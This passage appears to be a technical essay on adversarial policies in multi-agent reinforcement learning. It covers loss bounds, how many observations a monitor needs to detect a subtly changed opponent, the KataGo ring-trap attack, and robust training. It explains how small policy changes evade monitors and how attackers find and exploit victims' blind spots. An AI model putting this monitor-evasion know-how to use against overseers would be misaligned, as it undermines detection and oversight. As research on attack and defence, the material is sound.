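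This is a problem for anyone who builds a copy of a partner from recordings of normal play. The recordings never include the annex, so a copy can match them perfectly and reproduce every agent's return while behaving arbitrarily there. An arrangement that was stable with the original partner may no longer be stable with the copy once an agent enters the annex.

The policy change ε is the largest change in any state, visited or not, and in the example it is 1. If it had been 0.01, moving to the annex would have been worth only 0.99 points and the victim would have stayed at home. In general, if the agents start at a Nash equilibrium and their joint policy changes by at most ε in every state, no agent can gain more than 2B(ε) by deviating. Neither the average policy change over visited states nor a comparison of values gives this guarantee.

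### Opponents that react

The comparisons above cover only opponents whose behaviour doesn't depend on the victim's policy. Suppose instead that the opponent cooperates in each game only if the victim cooperated in the one before. If we hold the opponent's actual moves fixed, the victim would always have done better by defecting. But if the victim had defected, the opponent would have defected in the next game.

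Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, use policy regret, which compares the victim's performance with how the best fixed policy would have done if the opponent had reacted to that policy instead. They let the opponent choose its policy for each episode by any rule that depends on the victim's current and past policies. They show how much must be assumed about that rule before the victim can learn.

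| Opponent's rule | Policy regret over T episodes |
|---|---|
| May depend on every past policy | Can grow in proportion to T |
| Ignores the victim but varies between episodes | Can grow as √T times a factor exponential in the size of the game |
| Fixed, depends only on the victim's current policy | Can be as large as T or the number of victim policies, whichever is smaller |
| Fixed, depends only on the current policy, and consistent | About √T |

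The opponent in the first row can remember what the victim did in the first episode and punish the victim for it in every later one. The third row limits the opponent to a fixed rule, but that rule can still respond well to one victim policy and badly to all the others, so the victim may have to find the right policy by trial and error. A game with 10 states, 10 steps and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies to try.

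The lock cannot arise if the opponent is consistent, meaning that whenever two victim policies agree in a given state at a given step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. The victim can then learn the opponent's responses state by state. For opponents that remember several episodes, Nguyen-Tang and Arora still get √T regret, but with a factor that grows when some reachable states are very rarely visited. Their method also has to keep the same policy for long stretches, because after every switch the opponent is reacting to a mixture of old and new policies.

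Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested opponent, but this seems too strong for games with more than one step. A competent opponent's best move now usually depends on what the victim will do later, so its best response may well differ between two victim policies that agree in this state but differ in the next. Their guarantee does tolerate small departures from consistency. If the opponent's action probabilities against two such policies can differ by a factor of up to e^ζ, the regret grows by an amount proportional to ζT.

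Limiting the total size of the opponent's reactions also helps, even if the opponent is not consistent and has a long memory. If its action probabilities stay within ε of the benign policy after every possible history, the coupling argument works as before. A victim that keeps playing its best response to the benign opponent then has a policy regret of at most 2B per episode, though the regret per episode may not shrink however long the victim plays.

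## Could a monitor notice the change?

A limit on the policy change also limits how different the game can look to someone watching it. Earlier attackers with full control were easy to spot. In two of the simulated contests in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), the adversary never stands up, and Liu and colleagues remark that a static image is enough to reveal such an attack. They argue that a small ε makes an attack much harder to see, because the state-visitation bound then keeps the distribution of states close to the original, and the victim's induced transitions also change little. They add that a monitor often can't compare actions or rewards, since these may be private to each agent.

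### One snapshot or a whole game

The state-visitation distribution describes a single state drawn at random from the game. Suppose a monitor sees one such state and has to say whether the opponent has changed, when both answers are equally likely beforehand. The best possible rule gives the right answer with probability

(1 + total variation distance)/2,

where the distance is between what the monitor would see in the two cases. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, state this standard result for any number of observations. In version B of the two-state game, where failures are temporary, a policy change of ε = 0.01 moves 1.92 per cent of the discounted time at γ = 0.99. A monitor with one snapshot is therefore right 51 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

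A monitor that keeps watching sees a whole run. By the earlier coupling argument, after T opponent actions,

total variation distance between T-step runs ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is 0.634. Version B reaches it because the benign game never fails and the first harmful action always causes a failure. A monitor that reports a change whenever a failure occurs is right 82 per cent of the time after 100 steps of the same attack.

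The state-visitation distribution can even stay the same when the opponent's policy changes. Suppose a game has two states, starts in each with probability 0.5, and moves to the other state whenever the opponent plays "switch". The benign opponent switches 50 per cent of the time. If that falls to 49 per cent, each state still takes up half of the discounted time, so the distribution doesn't change. But a monitor that counts moves between states will eventually detect the change, because the game now stays in the same state slightly more often.

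The limit on runs supports part of Liu and colleagues' claim. For any monitor that has seen T steps, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing the change is at least (1 − ε)^T. At ε = 0.01, this sum can't fall below 0.1 until the monitor has seen 230 steps. A small ε therefore gives the attacker time before a monitor can reliably detect the change, and how much time depends on how the benign opponent behaves.

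### How many observations does it take?

Suppose the monitor makes n independent observations, and the policy change shifts the distribution of each by ε. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) proves that the distance between the distributions of the whole sequence with and without the change lies between roughly ε√n and εn, and that no estimate based only on the distances for individual observations can close this gap. Detecting the change therefore takes between order 1/ε and order 1/ε² observations.

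For an opponent with two actions, a formula shows where in this range a case falls. If the benign opponent plays the first action with probability p and the changed one with probability q, then by the result of Avital and colleagues the distance after n observations is, to within a constant factor,

min { 1, n|p − q|, √n |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q)) }.

When p is 0 and q is ε, this becomes large once n is around 1/ε, because a single harmful action proves that the policy has changed. When p is near 0.5, the last denominator is close to 1 and n has to be around 1/ε², because the monitor has to detect a small increase in an action that is already common.

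The number of observations a monitor needs depends on the Hellinger distance H, defined by H² = 1 − Σ_b √(p(b) q(b)), where p(b) and q(b) are the probabilities of action b under the two policies. For a fixed level of reliability, the monitor needs on the order of 1/H² observations. In the table, the opponent always changes by 0.01, and the last two entries in the right-hand column use a normal approximation.

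| Benign chance of the action | Changed chance | 1/H² | Observations needed to be right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 200 | 161 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 4,150 | about 3,400 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 20,000 | about 16,400 |

A lemma in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) gives a lower limit on the number of tosses needed in a case almost identical to the bottom row. If two coins land heads with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, the distance between the distributions of k tosses of each is at most 0.01 × √(2k), so no test can identify the coin correctly 90 per cent of the time with fewer than 3,200 tosses.

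A monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time isn't accurate enough when attacks are rare. If one game in 1,000 has a changed opponent, and the monitor is wrong one time in ten whether or not the opponent has changed, it raises about 100 false alarms for every attack. The number of observations needed grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls. To be right 99.9 per cent of the time, the monitor needs 619 observations in the top row and about 95,500 in the bottom one. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) derives a formula that also covers cases where one answer is much more likely beforehand, or where one kind of error matters more.

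### An alarm that comes too late

Version A, where failures are permanent, belongs in the top row of the table. With ε = 0.01, a monitor that watches the opponent's actions waits 100 steps on average to see the first harmful one, and half the time sees it within 69. The benign opponent never plays that action, so there are no false alarms, but the monitor detects the change too late to prevent the failure.

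How much an alarm helps depends on C, the victim's loss from one deviation. Suppose the alarm restores the benign opponent from the step after the first harmful action. That action comes at step t with probability 0.01 × 0.99^t, and discounting by 0.99^t gives an average weight of 0.5025, so the victim's expected loss is 0.5025 × C. In version A this is 50.25, the same as without a monitor. In version B the loss falls from 2.90 to 1.49. The alarm helps most in version C, where it takes two harmful actions to ruin the game. Against the opponent that always attacks an exposed game, it reduces the loss from 49.25 to 0.

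### When the monitor sees only states

States can't reveal more about the opponent than states and actions together, and they may reveal far less. One harmful action described earlier raises the chance of a failure only from 2 to 5 per cent. If the opponent starts to play it in one step out of a hundred, the chance of a failure rises from 2 per cent to 2.03 per cent. An observer of actions still needs 161 observations to be right 90 per cent of the time, while an observer of failures needs about 1.4 million.

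This is less alarming than it sounds, since a change that barely affects the states can do little damage through them. A similar limit applies to the loss as a whole. The victim's total return in a game is a function of its rewards, so if that total lies between 0 and R,

loss ≤ R × total variation distance between the two distributions of reward sequences.

An attack that lowers the victim's return by half of the largest possible return must therefore change the distribution of reward sequences by at least 0.5. A monitor with access to both distributions could tell them apart with at least 75 per cent accuracy after one complete game. If games can only be won or lost, the monitor needs only the results. For example, if the victim's chance of winning falls from 90 to 80 per cent, the monitor needs about 80 games to reach 90 per cent accuracy.

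Liu and colleagues' point about private rewards applies less here, because the victim can see its own rewards. A victim that has been badly harmed and has a reliable record of its past results has good evidence that something has changed, though the cause may be a fault or an ordinary update to its partner's policy.

### When the record of benign play is poor

The sample sizes above assume that the monitor knows exactly how the benign opponent behaves. In practice, somebody has to learn this from observation. If an opponent takes 299 actions in a given state and none is harmful, the monitor can be 95 per cent confident that the opponent's rate of harmful actions in that state is below 1 per cent. The monitor needs a separate record for each state unless it can generalize between them. In version C, there would be no record for the exposed state, although reaching that state would itself be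 a warning.

Vallinayagam and colleagues study tests in which the data's distributions may differ slightly from the assumed ones. If this error is small compared with H², the test needs about the same order of observations as it would without the error. When the changed opponent plays an action that the benign opponent never plays, H² is about 0.005 at ε = 0.01, so the record can be wrong by a fair fraction of ε. For the 50/50 opponent, H² is 0.00005, and the guarantee requires a record accurate to around one part in 20,000.

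Larger errors in the record can make the change much harder to detect. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct cases where a slightly larger error multiplies the number of observations needed by far more than a constant. In other cases, a test designed for slightly too small an error is barely better than guessing, with two error rates that add up to nearly 1 however much data it has. If the record may be wrong by as much as ε, the monitor can't rule out that the changed opponent is the benign one.

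Most detectors learn a model of normal behavior. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) trains a neural network alongside the agents to predict the other agents' action probabilities from local observations. Each agent uses these predictions to score how normal its teammates' behavior is. Kazari and colleagues report that, in simulations, the method detects state-of-the-art attacks and limits the effect of attacks it can't detect. Their later version, *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), handles continuous actions by predicting a normal distribution over them. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) also relies on observed actions, but it uses a running estimate of error to detect a policy switch and then picks a response to the most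 probable opponent policy.

A monitor could also compare agents with one another. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) does this for simulated traffic lights that have learned to communicate. It summarizes how each light moves between situations and actions, adds statistics from the communication model, and ranks the lights by how unusual they are. Its accuracy measure is the chance that a randomly chosen compromised light ranks above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5.

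When a tenth of 25 lights received inverted queue data, the combined method scored 0.843. When a tenth of the lights were coordinated to target the same phase, the method using behavior alone scored 0.917. With 100 lights, the combined method reached 0.982 both against that coordinated attack and against lights stuck on one phase. These results are encouraging, but a light stuck on one phase has usually changed far more than one action in a hundred. In the tests, the detector also received the fraction of lights that were compromised, and Murimi leaves open how to set a threshold without it.

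### What the RoboSumo experiments measured

Liu and colleagues compared what a victim observed when it faced a normal opponent with what it observed when it faced attackers with budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 (full control). They used RoboSumo, a simulated sumo contest between multi-legged robots, and ran contests between ants, between bugs and between spiders. The partial-control attackers shifted the distribution of observations less than the full-control attacker did, whether the shift was measured by squared Wasserstein-2 distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence or Hellinger distance. In a separate comparison, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 caused a much smaller visible shift than a full-control attacker that won equally often.

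None of these measures is the total variation distance that the proposition limits. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance depends on how far probability moves, so a tiny shift in every joint angle barely changes it but can bring the total variation distance close to 1. A defender could use the Hellinger distance to estimate roughly how many independent snapshots are needed to notice the change, but Liu and colleagues plot it only in scaled form.

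The proposition doesn't explain the smaller shifts either. They are an empirical finding about these attackers in these contests. At γ = 0.99, the published bound on the L1 distance is 59.4, 138.6 and 198 for the three budgets, though the distance can't exceed 2. Even the sharp bound is 1.93 at the smallest budget, 0.3. Liu and colleagues don't state a discount factor for RoboSumo, but the published bound would be below 2 at that budget only if γ were below 0.77, an effective horizon of about four steps.

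The choice of features also matters. Liu and colleagues filtered out features that varied little, but a quantity that never varies in benign play can be the best sign of an attack, as the failed state is in version B. They also list ten of the most variable features for each kind of opponent. In the bug contest, the partial-control attack kept eight of the original ten and the full-control attack kept five. In the other two contests, both attacks kept nine for the ants and six for the spiders.

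The experiments compare distributions of observations but do not test a detector on whole matches. At a budget of 0.3, the upper limit on the distance between runs passes 0.97 after ten steps, so the theory does almost nothing to rule out detection by a monitor that watches the match and knows how the benign opponent moves.

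## Why can adversarial policies still win?

The attackers behind the best-known adversarial policies choose every action the opponent takes and don't try to keep the change small, so β is 1 and ε can be 1 as well. At ε = 1, the worst-case formula allows the victim to lose everything, whatever the discount factor, so the results of these attacks can't contradict the bounds. The experiments do show how trained victims lose in practice, and that the size of the policy change is a poor predictor of the damage.

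### An opponent that lies down

*Adversarial Policies* used four simulated contests between robots: a penalty shootout, a race in which one humanoid tries to run past another, and sumo matches between humanoids and between four-legged "ants". The victims had trained by self-play, against old versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps. The attacker then trained for 20 million steps, with γ = 0.99, against a victim whose policy was fixed. The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not the inside of its neural network.

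In the race, a normal blocker stops the victim in 47 per cent of games. The adversarial blocker stops the victim in 86 per cent. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the victim falls over without being touched.

The victim lost to the adversarial blocker because of what it saw the blocker do. An experiment tested this by hiding the opponent from the victim, with the opponent's observed position fixed at a typical starting value. This hurt the victim against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 per cent, but the victim now won 99 per cent of games against the adversarial blocker.

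Blindfolding the victim changes neither the game nor the opponent's policy, so ε stays the same. It does change C, the harm from one deviation, because C includes the victim's own reactions. An arm movement that touches nobody can lower the victim's return only if the victim sees it and responds badly.

A lifeless opponent that applies no force at all wins less than 1 per cent of races. A normal blocker almost never applies zero force, so the total variation distance between the two policies is 1 or very close to it. Two policy changes of about the largest possible size therefore have opposite effects on the victim's win rate, which rises from 53 per cent to over 99 against the lifeless opponent but falls to 14 against the adversarial policy.

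Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why the victim falls either. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the victim's network during normal games. The adversarial opponent produced the least likely activity under this model. An opponent that moved at random came close, but it too won less than 1 per cent of races. The attacker had to search for the particular unfamiliar positions that the victim handles badly.

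The search didn't always succeed. In humanoid sumo, an attacker that falls over loses at once, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88 per cent of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the attacker won less often than a normal opponent did. Attackers also did poorly against ants. The researchers attribute this to the ant having fewer joints with which to confuse a victim. Its joint positions make up 15 of the numbers the victim observes, compared with 24 for a humanoid.

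### Beyond zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, an attacker that maximizes its own reward also does the most harm to the victim. Many games aren't zero-sum, because they give both players a reward for a draw or give out rewards during play. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains an attacker to maximize its own value minus the victim's.

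The attack method uses inequalities from the same family as the victim's guarantees. Its derivation proves the performance difference lemma for a fixed victim and a changing opponent, then bounds the error of the first-order estimate as Schulman and colleagues do. The attacker can then identify which small changes to its policy will reliably widen the gap in value. The final algorithm replaces the theoretical penalty on large changes with a rule that takes less computation and has a similar effect. Each update is small, but the method does not limit how far the attacker ends up from the benign policy.

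In the strategy game StarCraft II, this attacker won 98 per cent of games, while the earlier method won 31 per cent. Guo and colleagues also repeated the blindfold test, in which the victim can't see the opponent. In the race, the blindfold raised the share of games the victim won or drew from 26 to 98 per cent. In StarCraft II, it raised the share only from 2 to 24 per cent, so most of that attacker's success didn't depend on what the victim could see of it.

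In ant sumo, the blindfold made almost no difference. The attacker had learned to jump out of the arena before touching its opponent, which counts as a draw, and it avoided defeat this way in about 88 per cent of matches. The victim lost much of its value without making any mistake, and better perception wouldn't have helped it.

### Superhuman Go programs

The robots in these experiments were not especially good at their sports, but adversarial policies can also beat much stronger players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

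The resulting policy won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The policy gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. More search helps KataGo, but slowly. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the policy still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

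The attacker isn't good at Go in general, and human amateurs beat it. But its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. A Go expert among the researchers learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

In all of these attacks, the attacker fully controlled the opponent. If the opponent makes 125 moves in a game and an attacker replaces each with probability 0.01, the bound for games that are won or lost allows the victim's chance of winning to fall by up to 72 percentage points. But an attacker that gets one or two moves per game, at times it can't choose, would probably struggle to build a trap that takes a long series of coordinated moves. Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker with partial control, so this is a guess.

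### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions that contain the trap. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training against the repaired program, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same trap.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others.

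| Repair | Result against a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice from trap positions, KataGo version of December 2023 | Attacker wins 91% at 512 visits, with a different trick |
| The same, version of May 2024 | Attacker wins 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | Attacker wins 81% at 512 visits |
| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | The ring trap still works |

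The program that went through nine rounds usually beat every attacker it had trained against. Training the new attacker in the third row took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the program. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both players misjudge. These positions are blind spots, like the exposed state in version C of the two-state game.

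The inequalities help to explain why such repairs work so poorly against new attackers. Suppose a repaired program always beats one attacker. Over 125 moves, the bound guarantees the program a 90 per cent win rate against a second attacker only if that attacker changes no more than about one move in 1,200. A retrained attacker can differ by more than that.

Guo and colleagues saw a similar failure in StarCraft II. A victim retrained against the earlier attack won or drew 87 per cent of games against it, but only 4 per cent against their own attack.

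As of June 2024, none of the tested repairs had withstood a newly trained attacker, though some had increased the compute needed for an attack. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops attacks that combine large language models with a search for critical states. An attacker that can choose when to attack falls outside the partial-control model.

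### Measured damage at three budgets

Liu and colleagues compared different budgets, which is rare. Their attackers achieved the following scores against RoboSumo victims with no special defence, counting a draw as half a win.

| Attack budget | Attacker's score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 |

A larger budget does more damage, as the bounds suggest. But we can't use the scores to test the size of the bounds. At a budget of 0.3, the bound for win-or-lose contests allows the victim's score to fall by 0.97 after ten steps, so almost any result would have been consistent with it. The victim's loss is also unknown, because the table has no score for a budget of 0 to compare against.

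An attacker that learns by trial and error may also miss the best attack, so its score is only a lower bound on the best attack's score. The inequalities give an upper bound. At a budget of 0.3, the best attack's score is between 0.59 and 1.

The pattern of the scores is more informative. A straight line from 0.48 at a budget of 0 to 0.90 at full control passes within 0.02 of both other scores. In version A, by contrast, the first few per cent of the budget cause nearly all the damage. If the true starting score is near 0.48, small budgets do much less harm in these sumo contests than in the worst case, and a victim can recover from many single hostile actions. Three scores and a guessed starting point are weak evidence, however, and scores at budgets below 0.1 would be the most useful to measure.

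### A small change in what?

Liu and colleagues contrast Markov games with supervised learning, where tiny input changes can flip a model's answer. They rely on a Lipschitz bound on the victim's value, which limits the change in value to a fixed multiple of the change in the opponent's policy. But that multiple is 20,000 at γ = 0.99, and the contrast also uses two different measures of a small change.

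An attack on an image classifier typically changes many pixels slightly, whereas a policy change of 0.01 lets the opponent change one action in a hundred by any amount. The equivalent for a classifier would be to replace 1 per cent of its test images with arbitrary ones, which can lower its accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. By that measure, classifiers also satisfy a Lipschitz condition, with a far smaller constant than victims in Markov games.

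We can also make the comparison the other way round, by slightly perturbing what a reinforcement-learning agent observes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested this on agents that play four Atari games and found that all three training algorithms produced vulnerable policies. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found that carefully chosen perturbations were about ten times as effective as random noise. Trained agents are therefore fragile in the same way as classifiers. This is consistent with the Lipschitz condition, which doesn't limit the effect of perturbed observations.

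An adversarial policy can exploit this fragility without tampering with the victim's sensors. The victim sees the opponent's body, so a slight movement by the opponent slightly changes the victim's input. Wang and colleagues note that in simulated robotics, an attacker can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions.

The size of the policy change behind such a movement depends on how much the opponent randomizes. Between two deterministic policies, D(s) can only be 0 or 1, so ε is 1 if they differ in even one state. If one policy holds a robot's arm one degree higher throughout the game, averaging D(s) over the states visited still gives 1.

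### A tenth of a standard deviation

Many robot policies randomize their actions. The network outputs a target for each joint, and the policy samples the action from a normal distribution around that target. Suppose an opponent has eight joints with independent noise, and a change in its policy shifts each target by a tenth of that joint's standard deviation. Someone who saw only one action could hardly tell that the policy had changed.

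To find the total variation distance, measure each joint in units of its own standard deviation. The old and new distributions then have the same round shape, with centres a distance

δ = 0.1 × √8 = 0.283

apart. They differ only along the line between the centres, so the problem reduces to two normal curves in one dimension, and

total variation distance = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1 = 0.112,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For small shifts this is about 0.4δ. At γ = 0.99, a policy change of 0.112 allows a worst-case loss of 93 points out of 100.

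| Shift of each joint, in standard deviations | Total variation distance | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 0.112 | 93 |
| 1 | 0.843 | 99.8 |
| 10 | almost 1 | almost 100 |

The same physical movement can belong in any of these rows, depending on how noisy the opponent's actions are. If the noise becomes ten times smaller, the case moves down one row, and with no noise the distance is exactly 1. To keep the worst-case loss below 10 points, each joint may shift by only about a thousandth of its standard deviation.

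Few real victims would lose 93 points because an opponent shifted its joints this little, but the bound must also hold when any difference between two actions is disastrous.

### Measuring how far the actions move

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the old and new actions are. It is the smallest average distance between them over all ways of pairing them.

A bound on the victim's loss follows from the performance difference lemma, with one extra assumption. Suppose that moving the opponent's action by a distance x never changes the victim's return Q(s, b) by more than Kx. If the Wasserstein distance between the benign and changed policies is at most w in every state, then one changed step costs the victim at most Kw, so

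loss ≤ K w/(1 − γ).

The earlier bound εC/(1 − γ) is the special case where any two different actions are a distance of 1 apart, so K equals C and w equals ε.

The difficulty is finding K. Start two copies of the benign game a small distance apart, and suppose each step multiplies the average distance between them by at most L. Suppose also that the victim's mean reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between states, and that the opponent's action affects the reward only through the next state, which moves no further than the action does. Adding up the discounted differences in reward gives

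K = γ/(1 − γL), provided that γL is below 1.

With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.01, the loss is at most 9.1 points if L = 0.9, when small disturbances die away. The limit rises to 99 points if L = 1, and to 9,900 if L = 1.01, when disturbances grow by 1 per cent per step. If they grow slightly faster than that, there is no finite limit.

L depends on the victim as well as on the physics, because the victim reacts to what it sees. If a small change in the opponent's pose makes a runner fall over, two nearly identical games reach very different states within a few steps, and L is large. The Wasserstein bound therefore requires some assurance that the victim doesn't overreact to small changes, but many adversarial policies exploit such overreactions. The total variation bound doesn't require this assurance because it already covers the worst possible reaction.

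The assumption about rewards also fits poorly in contests with a winner. A runner gets the full reward for crossing the finish line and nothing for stopping just short of it. Go doesn't even have a natural distance between moves, because placing a stone one point to the left can decide whether a whole group survives.

In RoboSumo, the attackers with budgets of 0.2 and 1 won equally often but shifted the victim's observations by very different amounts, so the size of that shift was a poor guide to how much the victim lost.

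## Can a limit on the opponent's change be turned into a defence?

The bounds so far cover every game with a given discount factor and policy change, but a designer usually has one game in mind and one victim to deploy. If that game is finite and its rules are known, the designer can calculate the worst loss a partial-control attacker could cause instead of relying on a bound.

The calculation uses a device from a proof by Liu and colleagues. An attacker that chooses the opponent's action with probability β is in the same position as an attacker with full control of a modified game, whose rewards and transitions are

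r_β(s, a, b) = (1 − β) Σ_b′ μ(b′ | s) r(s, a, b′) + β r(s, a, b),

P_β(s′ | s, a, b) = (1 − β) Σ_b′ μ(b′ | s) P(s′ | s, a, b′) + β P(s′ | s, a, b).

The benign policy's share of the turns is now part of the game's rules. The attacker picks b at every step, but its choice changes the next-state probabilities by at most β.

Suppose the victim also keeps to a fixed policy π. Its actions can then be averaged out too, which leaves the attacker as the only agent with a decision to make, in an ordinary Markov decision process. Let r_π(s, b) and P_π(s′ | s, b) be the original rewards and transitions averaged over the victim's action. The victim's worst-case value W then satisfies

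W(s) = (1 − β) Σ_b μ(b | s) q(s, b) + β min_b q(s, b),

q(s, b) = r_π(s, b) + γ Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s, b) W(s′).

Value iteration, the standard method, starts from any guess for W and applies these equations repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 920 passes are enough to reduce an error of 100 points to 0.01.

With a budget of 0.01 at γ = 0.99, the exact worst-case losses in versions A, B and C are 50.25, 2.90 and 0.96 points, as found earlier. The worst-case formula gives an upper bound of 50.25 for all three. An attacker that remembers the whole game can't cause more than the exact losses, because nothing in the decision process depends on the past. If an attacker takes over whole games with probability β, the designer can run the same calculation assuming the attacker has full control, then multiply the loss by β.

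Under a total variation limit, only the step inside each state changes. The worst opponent moves a share ε of the probability from the actions with the highest q to the action with the lowest.

All this requires the benign policy, the victim's policy and a set of states small enough to go through repeatedly. Go has far too many positions for this, and a simulated robot's states are continuous.

### Choosing the victim with the best worst case

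A designer who can still change the victim will want the policy that does best against its own worst attacker. Liu and colleagues define the exploitability of a victim policy as

Expl(π) = − min_σ V(π, (1 − β)μ + βσ),

which is its worst-case value with the sign reversed, so lower is better. In version A at β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 it is −49.75 for every victim, because the victim's actions have no effect. No training method can help there.

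Suppose the victim must choose, before the game starts, between relying on the opponent as in version A and working alone for a reward of 0.8 per step. Working alone is worth 80 points whatever the opponent does. Relying on the opponent is worth 100 points if there is no attack, 90.9 at a budget of 0.001 and 49.75 at a budget of 0.01. Working alone becomes the more robust choice at a budget of about 0.0025. A designer who prepares for a budget of 0.01 therefore gives up 20 points if no attack comes. Preparing for 0.001 means relying on the opponent, which yields 30 points less than working alone if the budget turns out to be 0.01.

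The earlier bounds still limit the loss of the victim that is best against the benign opponent to B(β), so the most robust victim's worst-case value is at least the best benign value minus B(β). If a victim prepared for a budget β meets a larger budget β′, its value falls at most B(β′ − β) below the planned worst case, because the same attacker's mixtures under the two budgets differ by at most β′ − β in total variation. At γ = 0.99, underestimating the budget by 0.001 puts the victim's value at most 9.1 points below that worst case.

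### Letting the attacker learn faster

Exploitability is awkward to minimise directly because each evaluation requires solving the attacker's problem, and the result may have no gradient at some points. Liu and colleagues propose two training algorithms that work around this.

In the first method, the attacker computes a full best response to the current victim in every round. The victim then takes one small gradient step, treating that attacker as fixed. In the second method, which needs less computation, both agents take a single gradient step per round, but the attacker's steps are much larger. The attacker stays close to a best response because the victim changes slowly by comparison. Liu and colleagues call this timescale separation.

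Rock-paper-scissors shows why equal speeds can fail. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the attacker has full control, and the safest victim plays each move a third of the time. If the two players take turns switching to the best reply, they cycle through the three moves for ever. At each stage the victim plays only one move, so a new attacker could win every round against it.

Simultaneous gradient steps of equal size η fail more gradually. Each player's gain is the other's loss, so the steps move the pair of policies around the balanced point instead of towards it. The pair also moves slightly outwards each round, and the sum of the two squared distances from the balanced point grows by a factor of 1 + 3η² per round until some probability reaches zero. With η = 0.1, the sum doubles in about 23 rounds.

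Suppose instead that the attacker computes its best response. If the victim plays rock with probability 0.4 and the other two moves with 0.3 each, the attacker plays paper and gains 0.1 per round on average. When the victim responds with a step that moves 0.05 of probability from rock to scissors, the best attacker can gain only 0.05. Further steps of the same size make the victim cycle between strategies with an exploitability of 0.05, so its steps must be smaller, or shrink over time, to bring it closer to zero. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, four methods with equal speeds never reached a low exploitability in this game, but gradient steps against a best-responding attacker came close to zero.

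### Theorem 5.3 and its conditions

For a matrix game like this one, the argument is easy because exploitability is a convex function of the victim's policy. In a Markov game, exploitability generally isn't convex, because changing the victim's policy also changes how often play reaches each state. Gradient methods might then get stuck at a policy that no small step improves but that is far from the best.

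The modified game rules this out under certain conditions. Partial control of the original game is full control of the modified one, so Liu and colleagues can use gradient domination, a property of ordinary Markov games. Against a fixed attacker, the victim's shortfall from its best response is at most a constant times the largest improvement that the gradient predicts. If the gradient predicts no improvement in any direction, the victim is therefore already playing a best response. The same holds for the attacker.

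Theorem 5.3 then guarantees that, after enough rounds,

average of Expl(π₁), …, Expl(π_T) ≤ lowest possible exploitability + δ,

for any chosen error δ > 0, where π₁ to π_T are the victim's policies during training. The number of rounds is polynomial in 1/δ, the effective horizon, the numbers of states and actions, and a quantity called the mismatch coefficient.

For the algorithm with full best responses, Liu and colleagues give a bound on the number of rounds that grows as 1/δ². Their appendix derives this by bounding the shortfall by the square of a gradient's size. Gradient domination justifies only a bound by the size itself, since a function with a maximum as flat as that of −x⁴ satisfies the condition but violates the squared bound. Without the square, the same argument gives 1/δ⁴, which is still polynomial. For the algorithm with two learning speeds, the constants in the appendix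 imply about 1/δ¹⁰. Halving the error then takes about a thousand times as many rounds, compared with 16 times as many for full best responses, though each round with full best responses takes far more computation.

The theorem covers tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state, but not neural networks. It assumes exact gradients, though Liu and colleagues expect it to extend to gradients estimated from samples.

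The theorem also requires the mismatch coefficient to be finite. Each state has a ratio, which is the discounted share of time spent there divided by the probability of starting there. The mismatch for a pair of policies is the largest of these ratios. The coefficient is the highest mismatch that one side can produce with any policy when the other side plays a best response, using the best response with the lowest mismatch if there are several. Versions A, B and C always start in the working state, but an attacker can move the game to other states, so the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

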